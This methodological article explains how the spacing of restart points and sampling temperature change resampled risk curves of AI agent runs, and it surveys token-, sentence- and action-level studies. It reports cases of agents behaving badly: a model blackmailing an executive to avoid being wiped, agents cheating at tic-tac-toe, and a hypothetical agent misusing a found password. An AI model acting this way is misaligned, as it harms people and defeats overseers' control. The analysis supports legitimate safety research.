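# How resampling granularity and sampling temperature change the shape of agent risk curves

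## What a resampled risk curve measures

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or an email account. Agents sometimes finish a task in a way that does harm, for example by deleting data or blackmailing someone. A risk curve is a graph of how likely a harmful ending was at successive points in one run. To draw it, researchers take a completed run, let the agent continue many times from each of a series of points, and count the harmful endings for each point.

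Some of these curves stay flat and then jump between two neighbouring points, while others climb gradually. The difference matters for explaining or preventing the harm, but the agent is not its only cause. The spacing of the restart points and the randomness of the restarts can also turn one shape into the other.

### Agents, tokens and temperature

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the model produces text in response. If that text contains a tool call, a request such as "list the files in this folder", the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request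 to repair failing tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The record of such a run alternates between text from the model, including any reasoning, and text from the tools.

In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by whatever has happened since. The history up to a given point is therefore an exact piece of text that one can give back to the model. In very long runs, however, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it exceeds a set limit, and a restart from a later point has to use that version.

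Randomness enters the model's own text at every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a number, the temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i. The software draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out. The idea is older than language models, and *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues for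 it.

As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks that token. Token scores can't be divided by a T of exactly 0, so software that offers this setting usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

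These draws alone can lead the same agent to different outcomes. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,286 model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Lee attributes this variation to sampling alone, although tools that return different results at different times may add a little. Either way, each run is one draw from many possible runs, and its transcript does not show how the others would have ended.

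### From a recorded run to a curve

Call the completed run under study the recorded run. A cut point is a position in it from which the agent will start again. The prefix is everything in the run up to that position: the prompt, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. A replay is a fresh continuation from a prefix, carried through to its own ending. The risk curve is then

r(t) = P(harm | prefix up to t)

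or, in words, the probability that the agent ends in harm if it continues from the prefix that stops at t. If k out of S replays from that cut point end in harm, the estimate of r(t) is k/S.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that repair software, gives the closest published definition. Its curve plots the probability of success from each prefix, which is one minus the risk when failure counts as the harm. For a failed run, this curve starts at the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task and ends at zero. A risk curve for a harmful run starts at the agent's ordinary rate of harm on the task and ends at one.

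Researchers first choose cut points, which can fall after every token, sentence or tool call, or at wider intervals. This spacing is the granularity of the curve. They then start S replays from each cut point. Replays from the same cut point differ only in their random draws.

Replaying a model that only writes text requires just the prefix. An agent has usually changed something outside the text by the time of the cut, so each replay must start with those changes in place. Shen and colleagues recreate them by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computer system. After every command, they compare the output and the set of changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They discard the run at the first real mismatch. For their main agent, 24 of 94 runs failed this check because they printed values that vary from one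 execution to the next. The remaining curves therefore describe runs in which the agent's tools behaved fairly predictably.

Each replay has to run to its end. Interrupting the agent at the cut point and making it answer there would take less compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems, but they point out that a sentence may be necessary for the answer and still be almost certain to appear later in the reasoning. An interrupted model has not reached that sentence, so its answers make the earlier text look less important than it was.

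Someone then has to decide which endings count as harm. Shen and colleagues could rely on the tests that came with each programming task. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail, and had a second language model decide. The second model also sorted the responses into six categories, including explicit blackmail, veiled threats and acceptance of the situation. If veiled threats count as harm along with explicit blackmail, the curve can only be higher or the same at every point. The last step is to plot the share of harmful endings at each cut point against the cut point's position in the run.

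If r(t) is 0.6 after some sentence, six in ten continuations from there end in harm. The sentence itself may be harmless, and the agent may not have decided what to do. The value also applies only to one agent under one set of conditions, and the same prefix would have a different risk with a different prompt, temperature or set of tools. The time limit matters too. Shen and colleagues allow each run 100 steps and subtract the steps before the cut point from a replay's allowance, so a replay from step 60 has 40 left. They found that this shrinking allowance can cause part of a late fall in success.

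### Why the shape matters

A jump is a large change in the risk curve between two neighbouring cut points, and it suggests that one decision accounts for much of the risk. A researcher can search the short text between those points for an explanation, and a developer may be able to block the decision in future runs. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, for example, lets developers intercept a tool call before it runs. A slope suggests many small contributions to the risk. Blocking any one of them would achieve little, so it would make more sense to watch the agent throughout the run or change its instructions.

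Shen and colleagues call these two shapes a cliff and erosion. To tell them apart, they divide the largest single drop in the probability of success by the sum of all the drops, and they classify a failure as a cliff if this ratio is 0.5 or more. They compute the ratio on a fitted version of the curve that never rises, because random fluctuations would otherwise add false drops to the sum.

The usual alternative to resampling is to have a person or another model read the transcript and mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues object that such a label is a judgement about a text, made in hindsight by a reader who cannot know what the agent would have done if it had continued. Readers tend to notice an error message or a failing test, but the agent may have adopted the wrong idea that made the failure inevitable much earlier. A developer who restarts the agent at the error message would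 then restart it too late.

Lee argues, without using replays, that agents fail through gradual drift rather than a single pivotal mistake. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used, then measured how closely other runs kept to that list. Successful and failed runs of the same model were statistically indistinguishable through the first half of the run and clearly different by the end. After a call to a tool off the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because keeping to a list of tools is not the same as having a good chance of success. An early misjudgement could ruin that chance at once but affect the choice of tools only later. A risk curve could distinguish these two accounts, provided that its shape reflects the agent and not how finely the run was divided for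 resampling.

### An example with five choices

We can calculate a risk curve exactly, without replays, for a small artificial case. An agent makes five independent choices during a task, each either risky or cautious. At T = 1, each choice has a 0.4 probability of being risky. Harm occurs if at least three choices are risky. In the recorded run, the choices were risky, cautious, risky, risky, cautious, so the run ended in harm.

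Before the first choice, the risk is the probability of three or more risky choices out of five. The probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.230, of exactly four is 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.077, and of all five is 0.4⁵ = 0.010. The total is 0.317.

The first choice is risky, so harm now requires at least two more risky choices among the remaining four. The risk is one minus the probability of getting none or only one, which is 1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.525. The second choice is cautious, so harm still requires two risky choices, but only three choices are left, and the risk falls to 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The third choice is risky, so one more out of the last two is enough, and the risk rises to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The fourth choice is the third risky one, so harm is certain whatever the fifth choice is.

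| Choice just made | Risky choices still needed | Choices left | r(t) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 5 | 0.32 | |
| 1: risky | 2 | 4 | 0.52 | +0.21 |
| 2: cautious | 2 | 3 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| 3: risky | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | +0.29 |
| 4: risky | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.36 |
| 5: cautious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The changes come from the unrounded values.)

The first, third and fourth choices were all risky and equally probable, and the harm required all three. The fourth produces the largest rise, so a reader of the graph might mistake it for the decision that caused the harm. A risky choice raises the curve most when the outcome is likely to depend on it, and how likely that is depends on what the agent has already done and how much of the task remains. So even a perfectly measured rise does not show that the agent treated that moment differently from any other.

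The example is also close to the border between a cliff and erosion. Its largest rise is 42 percent of the sum of all rises, which would make it erosion. If we first fit a curve that never falls, weighting every point equally, the share becomes 53 percent and the same run counts as a cliff.

### Where the method came from

The method began with single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token, looking for places where a different token would have led to a different answer. At each position they tried the alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent, sampled 30 continuations from each, and averaged the final answers, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This took about a million tokens for every answer they analysed. In 2025 Bogdan and colleagues used sentences instead, with 100 replays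 from each. They argued that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps of reasoning. Macar and colleagues applied the sentence version to blackmail. In January 2026 Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, applied the method to agents that could cheat at tic-tac-toe. Their unit was the action, usually a tool call together with its result, because the companies that run closed models do not let outsiders restart a model partway through its output. They compared 20 replays from just before an action with 20 from just after it. In August 2026 Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, in *Forking Fast*, returned to tokens and sentences. They ran the replays at a temperature of 1 and varied both the number of replays and the spacing of the cut points to measure how much each affected the result.

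## How the spacing of cut points changes the size of jumps

The risk at a cut point depends on the prefix and on how the agent tends to continue from it, not on where the other cut points are. A coarse curve therefore consists of some of the fine curve's points, and the change between two neighboring points on the coarse curve is the sum of the fine curve's changes between them.

### Adding and cancelling

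Suppose we cut the run from the five-choice example only at the start, after the second choice and after the fourth. The risk at these points is 0.32, 0.35 and 1. The first choice raised the risk by 0.21 and the second lowered it by 0.17, so the two nearly cancel. The third and fourth choices raised it by 0.29 and 0.36, which merge into one jump of 0.65.

| Cut points after choice | Risk | Changes | Largest rise as a share of all rises |
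|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.32, 0.52, 0.35, 0.64, 1, 1 | +0.21, −0.17, +0.29, +0.36, 0 | 42% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.32, 0.35, 1 | +0.03, +0.65 | 95% |
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0.32, 0.52, 0.64, 1 | +0.21, +0.12, +0.36 | 53% |

If we apply Shen and colleagues' 50 percent threshold to the raw changes, the run counts as erosion in the first row and as a cliff in the other two. The last two rows differ mainly in where the cut points are, and that alone nearly halves the largest jump.

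Falls and rises also cancel out in real curves. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of a correct answer after every token of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, using 64 replays per position. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. It recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. With one cut point just before the first fall and the next after the recovery, the curve would show only a rise from 0.69 to 0.80. Such recoveries are common. Of the 358 solutions with at least one sharp fall, 32.4 percent still reached the correct answer.

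A search that begins with long segments and looks inside only those that seem important can miss jumps that cancel each other out. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes such a search for "pivotal tokens". The program compares the probability of success before and after a segment. If the difference is below a threshold, it leaves the segment alone. Otherwise, it splits the segment and repeats the comparison, down to single tokens. The search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the probability moves almost entirely in one direction. It doesn't in the report's example, a solution by GPT-4o, where one token turns a likely failure into a likely success and a later token puts the success at risk again. A segment containing both tokens could show too little overall change for the program to split it.

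Wide spacing also makes a jump harder to locate, since it could have happened at any token between two cut points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues compared coarser curves with a reference curve cut at every token. They measured the error as half the sum of absolute differences between the two answer distributions. With 30 replays per cut point, the error near forking points was 0.07 when the cuts were four tokens apart, 0.09 at eight and 0.16 at sixteen. Beyond sixteen it barely grew, because the coarse curve had already missed the fork. In flat regions the error grew more gradually.

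### Why the risk has no predictable direction

Suppose the recorded run is on-policy, meaning the agent produced it by ordinary sampling with the same model, prompt and decoding settings as the replays. Then the next change in risk has an expected value of zero.

The five-choice example shows why. Before the first choice the risk is 0.317. With probability 0.4 the agent makes a risky choice, and the risk becomes 0.525. With probability 0.6 it makes a cautious one, and the risk becomes 0.179. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.525 + 0.6 × 0.179 = 0.317, exactly the present risk. This has to be so, because the present risk already counts every continuation, and each continuation begins with one of the two choices. In general,

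r(t) = Σ P(next piece | prefix up to t) × r(prefix with that piece added)

where the sum covers everything that could come next. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. The pieces can be tokens, sentences or whole tool calls with their results. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove the same property for the probability that a reasoning model's final answer will be correct. It holds for any fixed way of continuing, but fails if the recorded run and the replays come from different distributions.

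Changes in a curve can be predictable if the curve is drawn from answers obtained by interrupting the model. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model, if stopped, would have given the correct answer. When they let it continue, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, so the fall was predictable. They also inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 such points. Only 32.2 percent of the answers were correct when they interrupted the model right after the insertion, but 93.6 percent were correct when they let it finish, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. A curve drawn from interruptions would therefore have dropped sharply at a point where the final accuracy barely changed.

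The martingale property also limits how much a single token can do. Let q be the probability of the token that the agent wrote, r′ the risk after it, and r″ the average risk after the alternatives. Then r = q r′ + (1 − q) r″, and therefore

r′ − r = (1 − q)(r′ − r″)

Two risks cannot differ by more than 1, so a token with probability q can change the risk by at most 1 − q. A token with a probability of 99 percent can change it by at most 0.01.

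This casts doubt on part of what Ko and colleagues report. Depending on the model, they place 9 to 48 percent of their sharp falls at tokens the model had a more than 99 percent chance of choosing. Yet they count a fall as sharp only if the estimated risk drops by at least 0.18. If the replays before and after such a token used the same settings, almost all of that drop must be estimation error. They tested so many tokens that chance differences between two sets of 64 replays are a likely cause.

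### The fixed sum of squared changes

Although the expected change is always zero, the expected size of the changes is not. Let r₀, r₁, …, rₙ be the risks at successive cut points, where rₙ is the outcome itself: 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The square of one change is

(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)² = rᵢ₊₁² − 2 rᵢ rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ²

Given the prefix at i, the expected value of rᵢ₊₁ is rᵢ, so the middle term has the same expected value as −2rᵢ². This leaves

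E[(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)²] = E[rᵢ₊₁²] − E[rᵢ²]

When we add these up over the whole run, every intermediate term cancels and the total is E[rₙ²] − r₀². Since rₙ is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its expected value is r₀. Hence

E[Σ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)²] = r₀ − r₀² = r₀(1 − r₀)

The expected total does not depend on the cut points. A curve with readings only at the start and end has the same expected total as one cut at every token. In the five-choice example, that total is 0.317 × 0.683 = 0.217.

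*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves this for the beliefs of a rational person who receives news about an uncertain event. In the paper, "movement" is the sum of squared changes in belief, and "uncertainty" is r(1 − r). Between any two moments, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the person knows the outcome, so total movement equals, on average, the uncertainty at the start.

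Adding cut points therefore divides a fixed total among more changes. If the total of 0.217 is spread evenly over five intervals, the typical change is √(0.217/5), or about 0.21. Over 500 intervals, it is √(0.217/500), or about 0.02. With a hundred times as many intervals, the typical change is a tenth as large.

The jump at a forking point doesn't shrink in this way. If one token raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.8, every interval containing that token includes the rise of 0.6, however short the interval is. Cutting more finely removes only the changes from surrounding tokens, so the jump is 0.6 once the interval is down to that single token. Cutting down to single tokens therefore shows whether a jump came from one token or was a sum of smaller changes.

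Both kinds of curve exist. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues ran 1,000 replays at every token and found that the distribution of answers was smooth almost everywhere but changed sharply at a few tokens. A clear example comes from their earlier work on GPT-3.5, where the correct answer to a question about an actress remained the most likely one until token 34, when the distribution collapsed to a wrong name.

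The identity also limits how often large jumps can occur. Each jump of at least h contributes at least h² to the sum, so the average number of such jumps per run is at most r₀(1 − r₀)/h². For the five-choice agent, this means an average of at most 0.87 jumps of 0.5 or more per run, at any granularity.

The sum of absolute changes has no such limit, as Augenblick and Rabin point out. Five changes of 0.21 add up to about 1, but 500 changes of 0.02 add up to about 10. If researchers divide the largest rise on an unfitted curve by the sum of all its rises, the ratio tends to fall as they add cut points, even if the run contains a forking point. A fitted curve that moves in only one direction avoids this problem because its changes add up to the difference between its first and last values.

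### What the average leaves open

The total of 0.217 is an average over all possible runs, including those that end without harm, and single runs can be far from it. If the five-choice agent makes three risky choices in a row, the run ends in harm and the squared changes add up to 0.157. If it alternates between risky and cautious choices, starting with a risky one, the run also ends in harm, but the squared changes add up to 0.573. Three cautious choices in a row settle the outcome with a total of only 0.036.

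The total for one run also depends on where the cut points are. In the recorded run, it is 0.285 with a cut after every choice and 0.421 with cuts only after the second and fourth. Other possible runs have lower totals with the wider spacing, and the average over all possible runs remains 0.217.

In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, which could happen on any day of a long campaign. An observer's belief in victory rises slightly each day without a gaffe and drops to zero on the day of one. Similarly, an agent might be heading for a harmful action but have a small chance, at every moment, of noticing the problem and stopping. Its risk curve would then rise smoothly in every harmful run and have one large fall in every harmless run. A researcher who studied only the harmful runs would find no decisive moment, because the agent's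 decision to stop occurs only in the harmless ones.

These totals are for exact risks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the identity to the beliefs of language-model agents and notes that errors in the estimates add twice their variance to each expected squared change. An estimated curve therefore moves more than the true one.

### Inside a tool call

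When researchers cut a run once per tool call, each interval spans a whole turn (the model's reasoning, any message, the call and its result), so a jump across it could come from any of these parts. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning made up between 29 and 68 percent of the tokens generated by two reasoning models, depending on the model and the task.

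Suppose an agent has to free some disk space, and harm means deleting files that someone needs. The risk is 0.30. At this point the agent almost always tries to connect to a backup server, which is reachable half of the time. If the connection works, the agent moves the old files there and the risk falls to 0.05. If it fails, the agent often deletes them and the risk rises to 0.55. In the recorded run the connection fails, so a curve cut once per tool call jumps by 0.25, and a reader might wrongly blame the decision to connect. An extra cut point between the call and its result shows that the risk is still 0.30 after the agent has written the call and rises only when the connection fails.

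Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the general form of this division. They insert an intermediate state between an agent's action and the environment's response:

r(after result) − r(before) = [r(after call) − r(before)] + [r(after result) − r(after call)]

They call the first bracket skill and the second luck. To measure r(after call), researchers have to execute the call again in each replay. If they paste in the recorded result instead, they measure r(after result) twice.

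The second bracket is zero if the same call always returns the same result. This can be misleading when the result contains something the agent didn't know. Suppose the agent opens a file that happens to contain a password, and then misuses the password. If the file is identical in every replay, the risk rises as soon as the agent writes the call to open it, before the agent knows what the file contains, because every replay from there goes on to read the password. Researchers would have to change the file to find out how much the password matters. Shen and colleagues kept only runs whose tools returned the same output each time, so nearly all the changes in risk on their curves fall on the agent's side of the division.

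The result of an action can strongly affect what an agent does next. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that models trained to use tools were more likely to call a tool again on the next turn if the previous call had failed. A unit that combines an action with its result, such as the one Kroiz and colleagues used, cannot separate the agent's reaction to the result from its choice of action.

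A further cut can separate the reasoning from the call. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used a small model to measure how predictable each token of a coding agent's output was. The reasoning was much less predictable than the call after it, whose form is largely fixed by syntax. Since a highly probable token can barely change the risk, most of the agent's contribution to the change in risk should come before the call, apart from a few open choices such as a file name. Pooling reasoning and calls made it harder to predict which code would fail.

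Cut points can also be placed at specific events in a task. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents notice risks, stops runs where the risk first appears and again just before the harmful call. In one scenario, an agent switching off household devices must leave the refrigerator and the security camera on. The first cut tests whether the agent recognises that some devices are unsafe to disable, and the second tests whether it uses the list it has retrieved to leave them on. Replaying runs from both points could distinguish a failure to recognise the danger from a failure to act on it.

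### The horizontal axis

The choice of horizontal axis changes how steep a jump looks, but not its height. Researchers can plot a risk curve against tokens or against tool calls, and the number of tokens per call varies. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model averaged 18 turns and 37,200 tokens of context with reasoning switched on, and 109 turns and 60,300 tokens with it off. That is roughly 2,100 tokens per turn with reasoning and 550 without. The same rise in risk over ten turns would look equally steep in both cases if plotted by turns, but almost four times as steep without reasoning if plotted by tokens.

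Much of a token axis covers text that the agent did not write. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that tool results took up the largest share of the context in runs of recent agents, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the risk rises by 0.4 between the start and end of a tool result, the line between the two readings slopes gently when the result is a 20,000-token log, but is almost vertical when the result is the word "denied".

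A third option is to plot progress through the run as a percentage, as *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) does for the actions of coding agents. This makes runs of different lengths comparable but stretches the short ones. One call takes up a tenth of the axis in a run of ten calls and a hundredth in a run of a hundred.

### Averaging several runs

Suppose ten harmful runs each have a risk of 0.2 until one call raises it to 1. This happens at the first call in the first run, the second call in the second run, and so on. The average of the ten curves rises evenly from 0.2 to 1, by 0.08 at every call, even though each run's risk rises in a single jump of 0.8.

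Psychologists have long known about this problem from studies of learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average performance improves gradually. According to *Slow or sudden*, averaging hid how quickly many animals went from novice to expert.

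Looking at single runs helps only if the measurements are good enough. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, neuroscientists fitted a gradual ramp and a single sudden change to individual recordings of a brain signal. The ramp fitted best for about half the recordings and the sudden change for the other half, so the researchers needed other evidence to argue for the ramp.

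The choice of runs can create the slope in an average risk curve. If researchers average the curves of all on-policy runs, keeping each finished run at its outcome of 0 or 1, the martingale property makes the expected average flat at r₀. If they average only the harmful runs, the average climbs because all of these runs must end at 1, and it would climb whether the individual curves jumped or rose gradually.

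Dropping finished runs from the average causes a different error. Zhou and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning at various lengths and measured how accurate its answers were. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among the solutions still in progress fell by 4.4 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The solutions that continued improved by 20.0 points, but the easier problems, which the model had mostly solved, left the group, and this lowered the average by 24.4 points. An average risk curve could similarly rise if harmless runs tend to finish early, even if the risk in every remaining run stays the same.

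## What curves cut at tokens, sentences and tool calls have shown

Researchers have resampled runs at tokens, sentences and tool calls, but mostly to study answers to questions. Only a few experiments involve agents that act. Kroiz and colleagues studied cheating at games, and *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) studied success at household tasks in a text simulation. The table lists the main experiments and their settings.

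| Experiment | Unit | Model and task | Replays | Temperature, where known | Recorded runs | Shape or main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Paths* | token | GPT-3.5, questions and stories | 30 per likely alternative token | – | greedy decoding | abrupt change in 0 to 63% of runs, depending on the task |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | token or sentence | two models with 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions | 200 per likely alternative token | 1 | greedy decoding | smooth except at a few forking points |
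| Bogdan and colleagues | sentence | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 100 | 0.6 | one correct and one incorrect run per problem | spikes and dips at certain sentences |
| Macar and colleagues, blackmail | sentence | four reasoning models | 100 | 0.7 | 20 per model, all ending in blackmail | average effects by type of sentence |
| Macar and colleagues, hints | sentence | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, multiple-choice questions | 100 | 0.7 | 40 that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it | gradual rise |
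| Kroiz and colleagues, o3 | action | o3, tic-tac-toe | 20 | – | two with cheating, two with a paid hint | largest changes at an early choice |
| Kroiz and colleagues, GPT-5 | action | GPT-5, tic-tac-toe | 20 | – | two with cheating, one with a paid hint | abrupt with cheating, gradual with the hint |
| Zhang | action | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | at least 3 per action tried | 0.7 | runs on a task list fixed in advance | measurable effect at 31% and 38% of actions |

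Several settings change from one row to the next, so we can't attribute a difference in shape to the unit alone. The two experiments with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B used the same unit, the same number of replays and almost the same temperature. Yet Bogdan and colleagues found sharp changes at certain sentences, while Macar and colleagues found a gradual rise. The difference must come from something else, such as the task, the choice of runs or the hint, which Macar and colleagues removed before starting the replays.

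The vertical axes also differ, and none of them shows quite the probability of harm. Bogdan and colleagues plotted the share of correct answers, Kroiz and colleagues plotted a ratio of two kinds of behaviour, and Zhang compared each action with its alternatives.

Most of these researchers also looked for tasks with uncertain outcomes. Bogdan and colleagues used only problems that their model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. Kroiz and colleagues gave the agent a legitimate alternative to cheating, because without one the models cheated either almost never or almost always. A curve usually moves little if the outcome is nearly settled at the start. With a starting probability r₀ between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected sum of squared changes, r₀(1 − r₀), is between 0.19 and 0.25. For an agent that does harm once in a thousand runs, it is about 0.001. Most of that agent's curves would be nearly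 flat, and the curve for a rare harmful run would have to climb from near zero to one.

### Tokens

In *Forking Paths*, Bigelow and colleagues tested statistically whether answers change abruptly at single tokens. They reduced each curve to one number per token, the distance between the distribution of answers at that token and the distribution at the start. They then fitted straight lines to these distances, allowing breaks between lines. They counted a run as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break. Because the lines could slope, a slow drift did not count as a break.

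The share of runs with a change point depended heavily on the task, even though the model (GPT-3.5), the unit and the number of replays stayed the same. It was 63 percent for joining the last letters of four names, between 27 and 43 percent for mathematics and knowledge questions, 7 percent for short stories, and zero for a puzzle about whether a coin still shows heads.

The coin puzzle was so easy that the model was practically certain of its answer from the first token, and the curve stayed almost flat. In the letter task, the distribution often stayed spread over several answers until the model wrote one out. Such a late jump shows when the model produced the answer, but it does not identify an earlier decision that explains it.

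The collapse at token 34 in the question about an actress happened earlier and is easier to explain. The model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer was Robin Tunney, but GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" and then named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the distribution of answers would have been completely different.

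In a physics question, the collapse came when the model wrote the first digit of the result. The digit 9 had a probability of 0.54 and the digit 8 had a probability of 0.29. Under the 1 − q limit, writing the 9 could change the probability of an answer by at most 0.46.

Some forks fell on tokens with no obvious meaning. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". In some other mathematics problems, the likely answer changed over a few tokens.

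A flat curve can also hide forks that the run did not take. At every token, Bigelow and colleagues considered the likely alternatives to what the model had written. They calculated the chance that ordinary sampling along the run would never pick an alternative that changed the distribution of answers by somewhat more than a shift from 50–50 to 85–15. In the coin puzzle, where no run had a change point, this chance averaged only 20 percent. Each such alternative may be too improbable to move the curve much when the model avoids it, but the chance of picking at least one grows over a whole run. The number of change points in a run was practically unrelated to this measure.

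A set of per-token examples from 2026 shows similar jumps in a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-30B. Each example takes a run that ended with the correct answer to an exam question and uses 20 replays after each token, at a temperature of 0.6. In one example, the model's chance of answering correctly rose from about 30 percent to about 80 percent after it wrote that something lies "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The word "anterior" had a probability of only 14 percent just before the model wrote it.

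These numbers are compatible with a fork at a single word. If the whole rise came from "anterior", the alternatives must have led to the correct answer about 22 percent of the time, since 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.86 × 0.22 = 0.30. In a second example, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 30 percent to between 80 and 100 percent when the model abruptly guessed "Option H". In a third, the chance rose in two stages, as the model recalled a study and then its conclusion.

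With 20 replays, single readings are rough, but these rises persisted over many tokens. However, the author hand-picked the examples, first sampling runs about every 100 tokens and then choosing interesting ones to examine in detail. They show that large jumps at a few words exist in reasoning models, but not how common they are.

Neither Bigelow study involved an agent. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues cut one model's outputs at every token and limited its continuations to 400 tokens, far fewer than an agent may write before a single tool call. Over a longer run, the effect of one token could be smaller because the model has more chances to correct a mistake, or larger if the token leads to an action the agent cannot undo.

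### Sentences

The mathematics solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so cutting after each sentence combined the changes from about 29 tokens. The curves had marked spikes and dips. Sentences in which the model planned its approach or went back on an earlier conclusion influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

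A calculation may barely change the curve even if the answer depends on it, because nearly every replay includes that calculation once the model has chosen a method.

If most replays from before a sentence contain an equivalent sentence, their outcomes will be similar to those of replays from after it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also compared the replays from after the sentence with only those from before it that had something with a different meaning at that position. They call the result counterfactual importance.

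Even this comparison can understate a sentence's effect if the model restates its content later. Suppose an agent resorts to blackmail with probability 0.8 if its reasoning ever mentions that it has leverage over someone, and with probability 0.2 if it doesn't. In the recorded run, the leverage first appears in sentence 12. In replays from just before that sentence, the leverage comes up immediately 50 percent of the time, later 40 percent of the time and never 10 percent of the time.

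The risk is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 before sentence 12 and 0.8 after it, so the curve rises by only 0.06. Among the replays where the agent wrote something else at that position, four fifths still mention the leverage later. Their risk is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 0.12 below the risk after sentence 12. Only a comparison with replays that never mention the leverage gives the full difference of 0.6.

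The risk curve is correct in this example, because blackmail was already likely before the agent wrote sentence 12. It would be a mistake to treat the rise of 0.06 as a measure of the idea's importance. Finer cuts would not help, since the idea reappears after the cut point.

Macar and colleagues encountered this problem in their blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an assistant that manages email for a company. It learns from the emails that an executive will have it wiped at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers recorded 20 runs that ended in blackmail, then started 100 replays from each sentence. Another language model labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

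No type of sentence clearly stood out by the ordinary measure of counterfactual importance. Macar and colleagues then tried to remove each sentence's content from the rest of the run. They resampled from the sentence and searched the new text for the closest match. If the match was similar enough, they resampled from there, repeating this until the content was gone or they reached a limit. The content's "resilience" is the number of rounds it survived.

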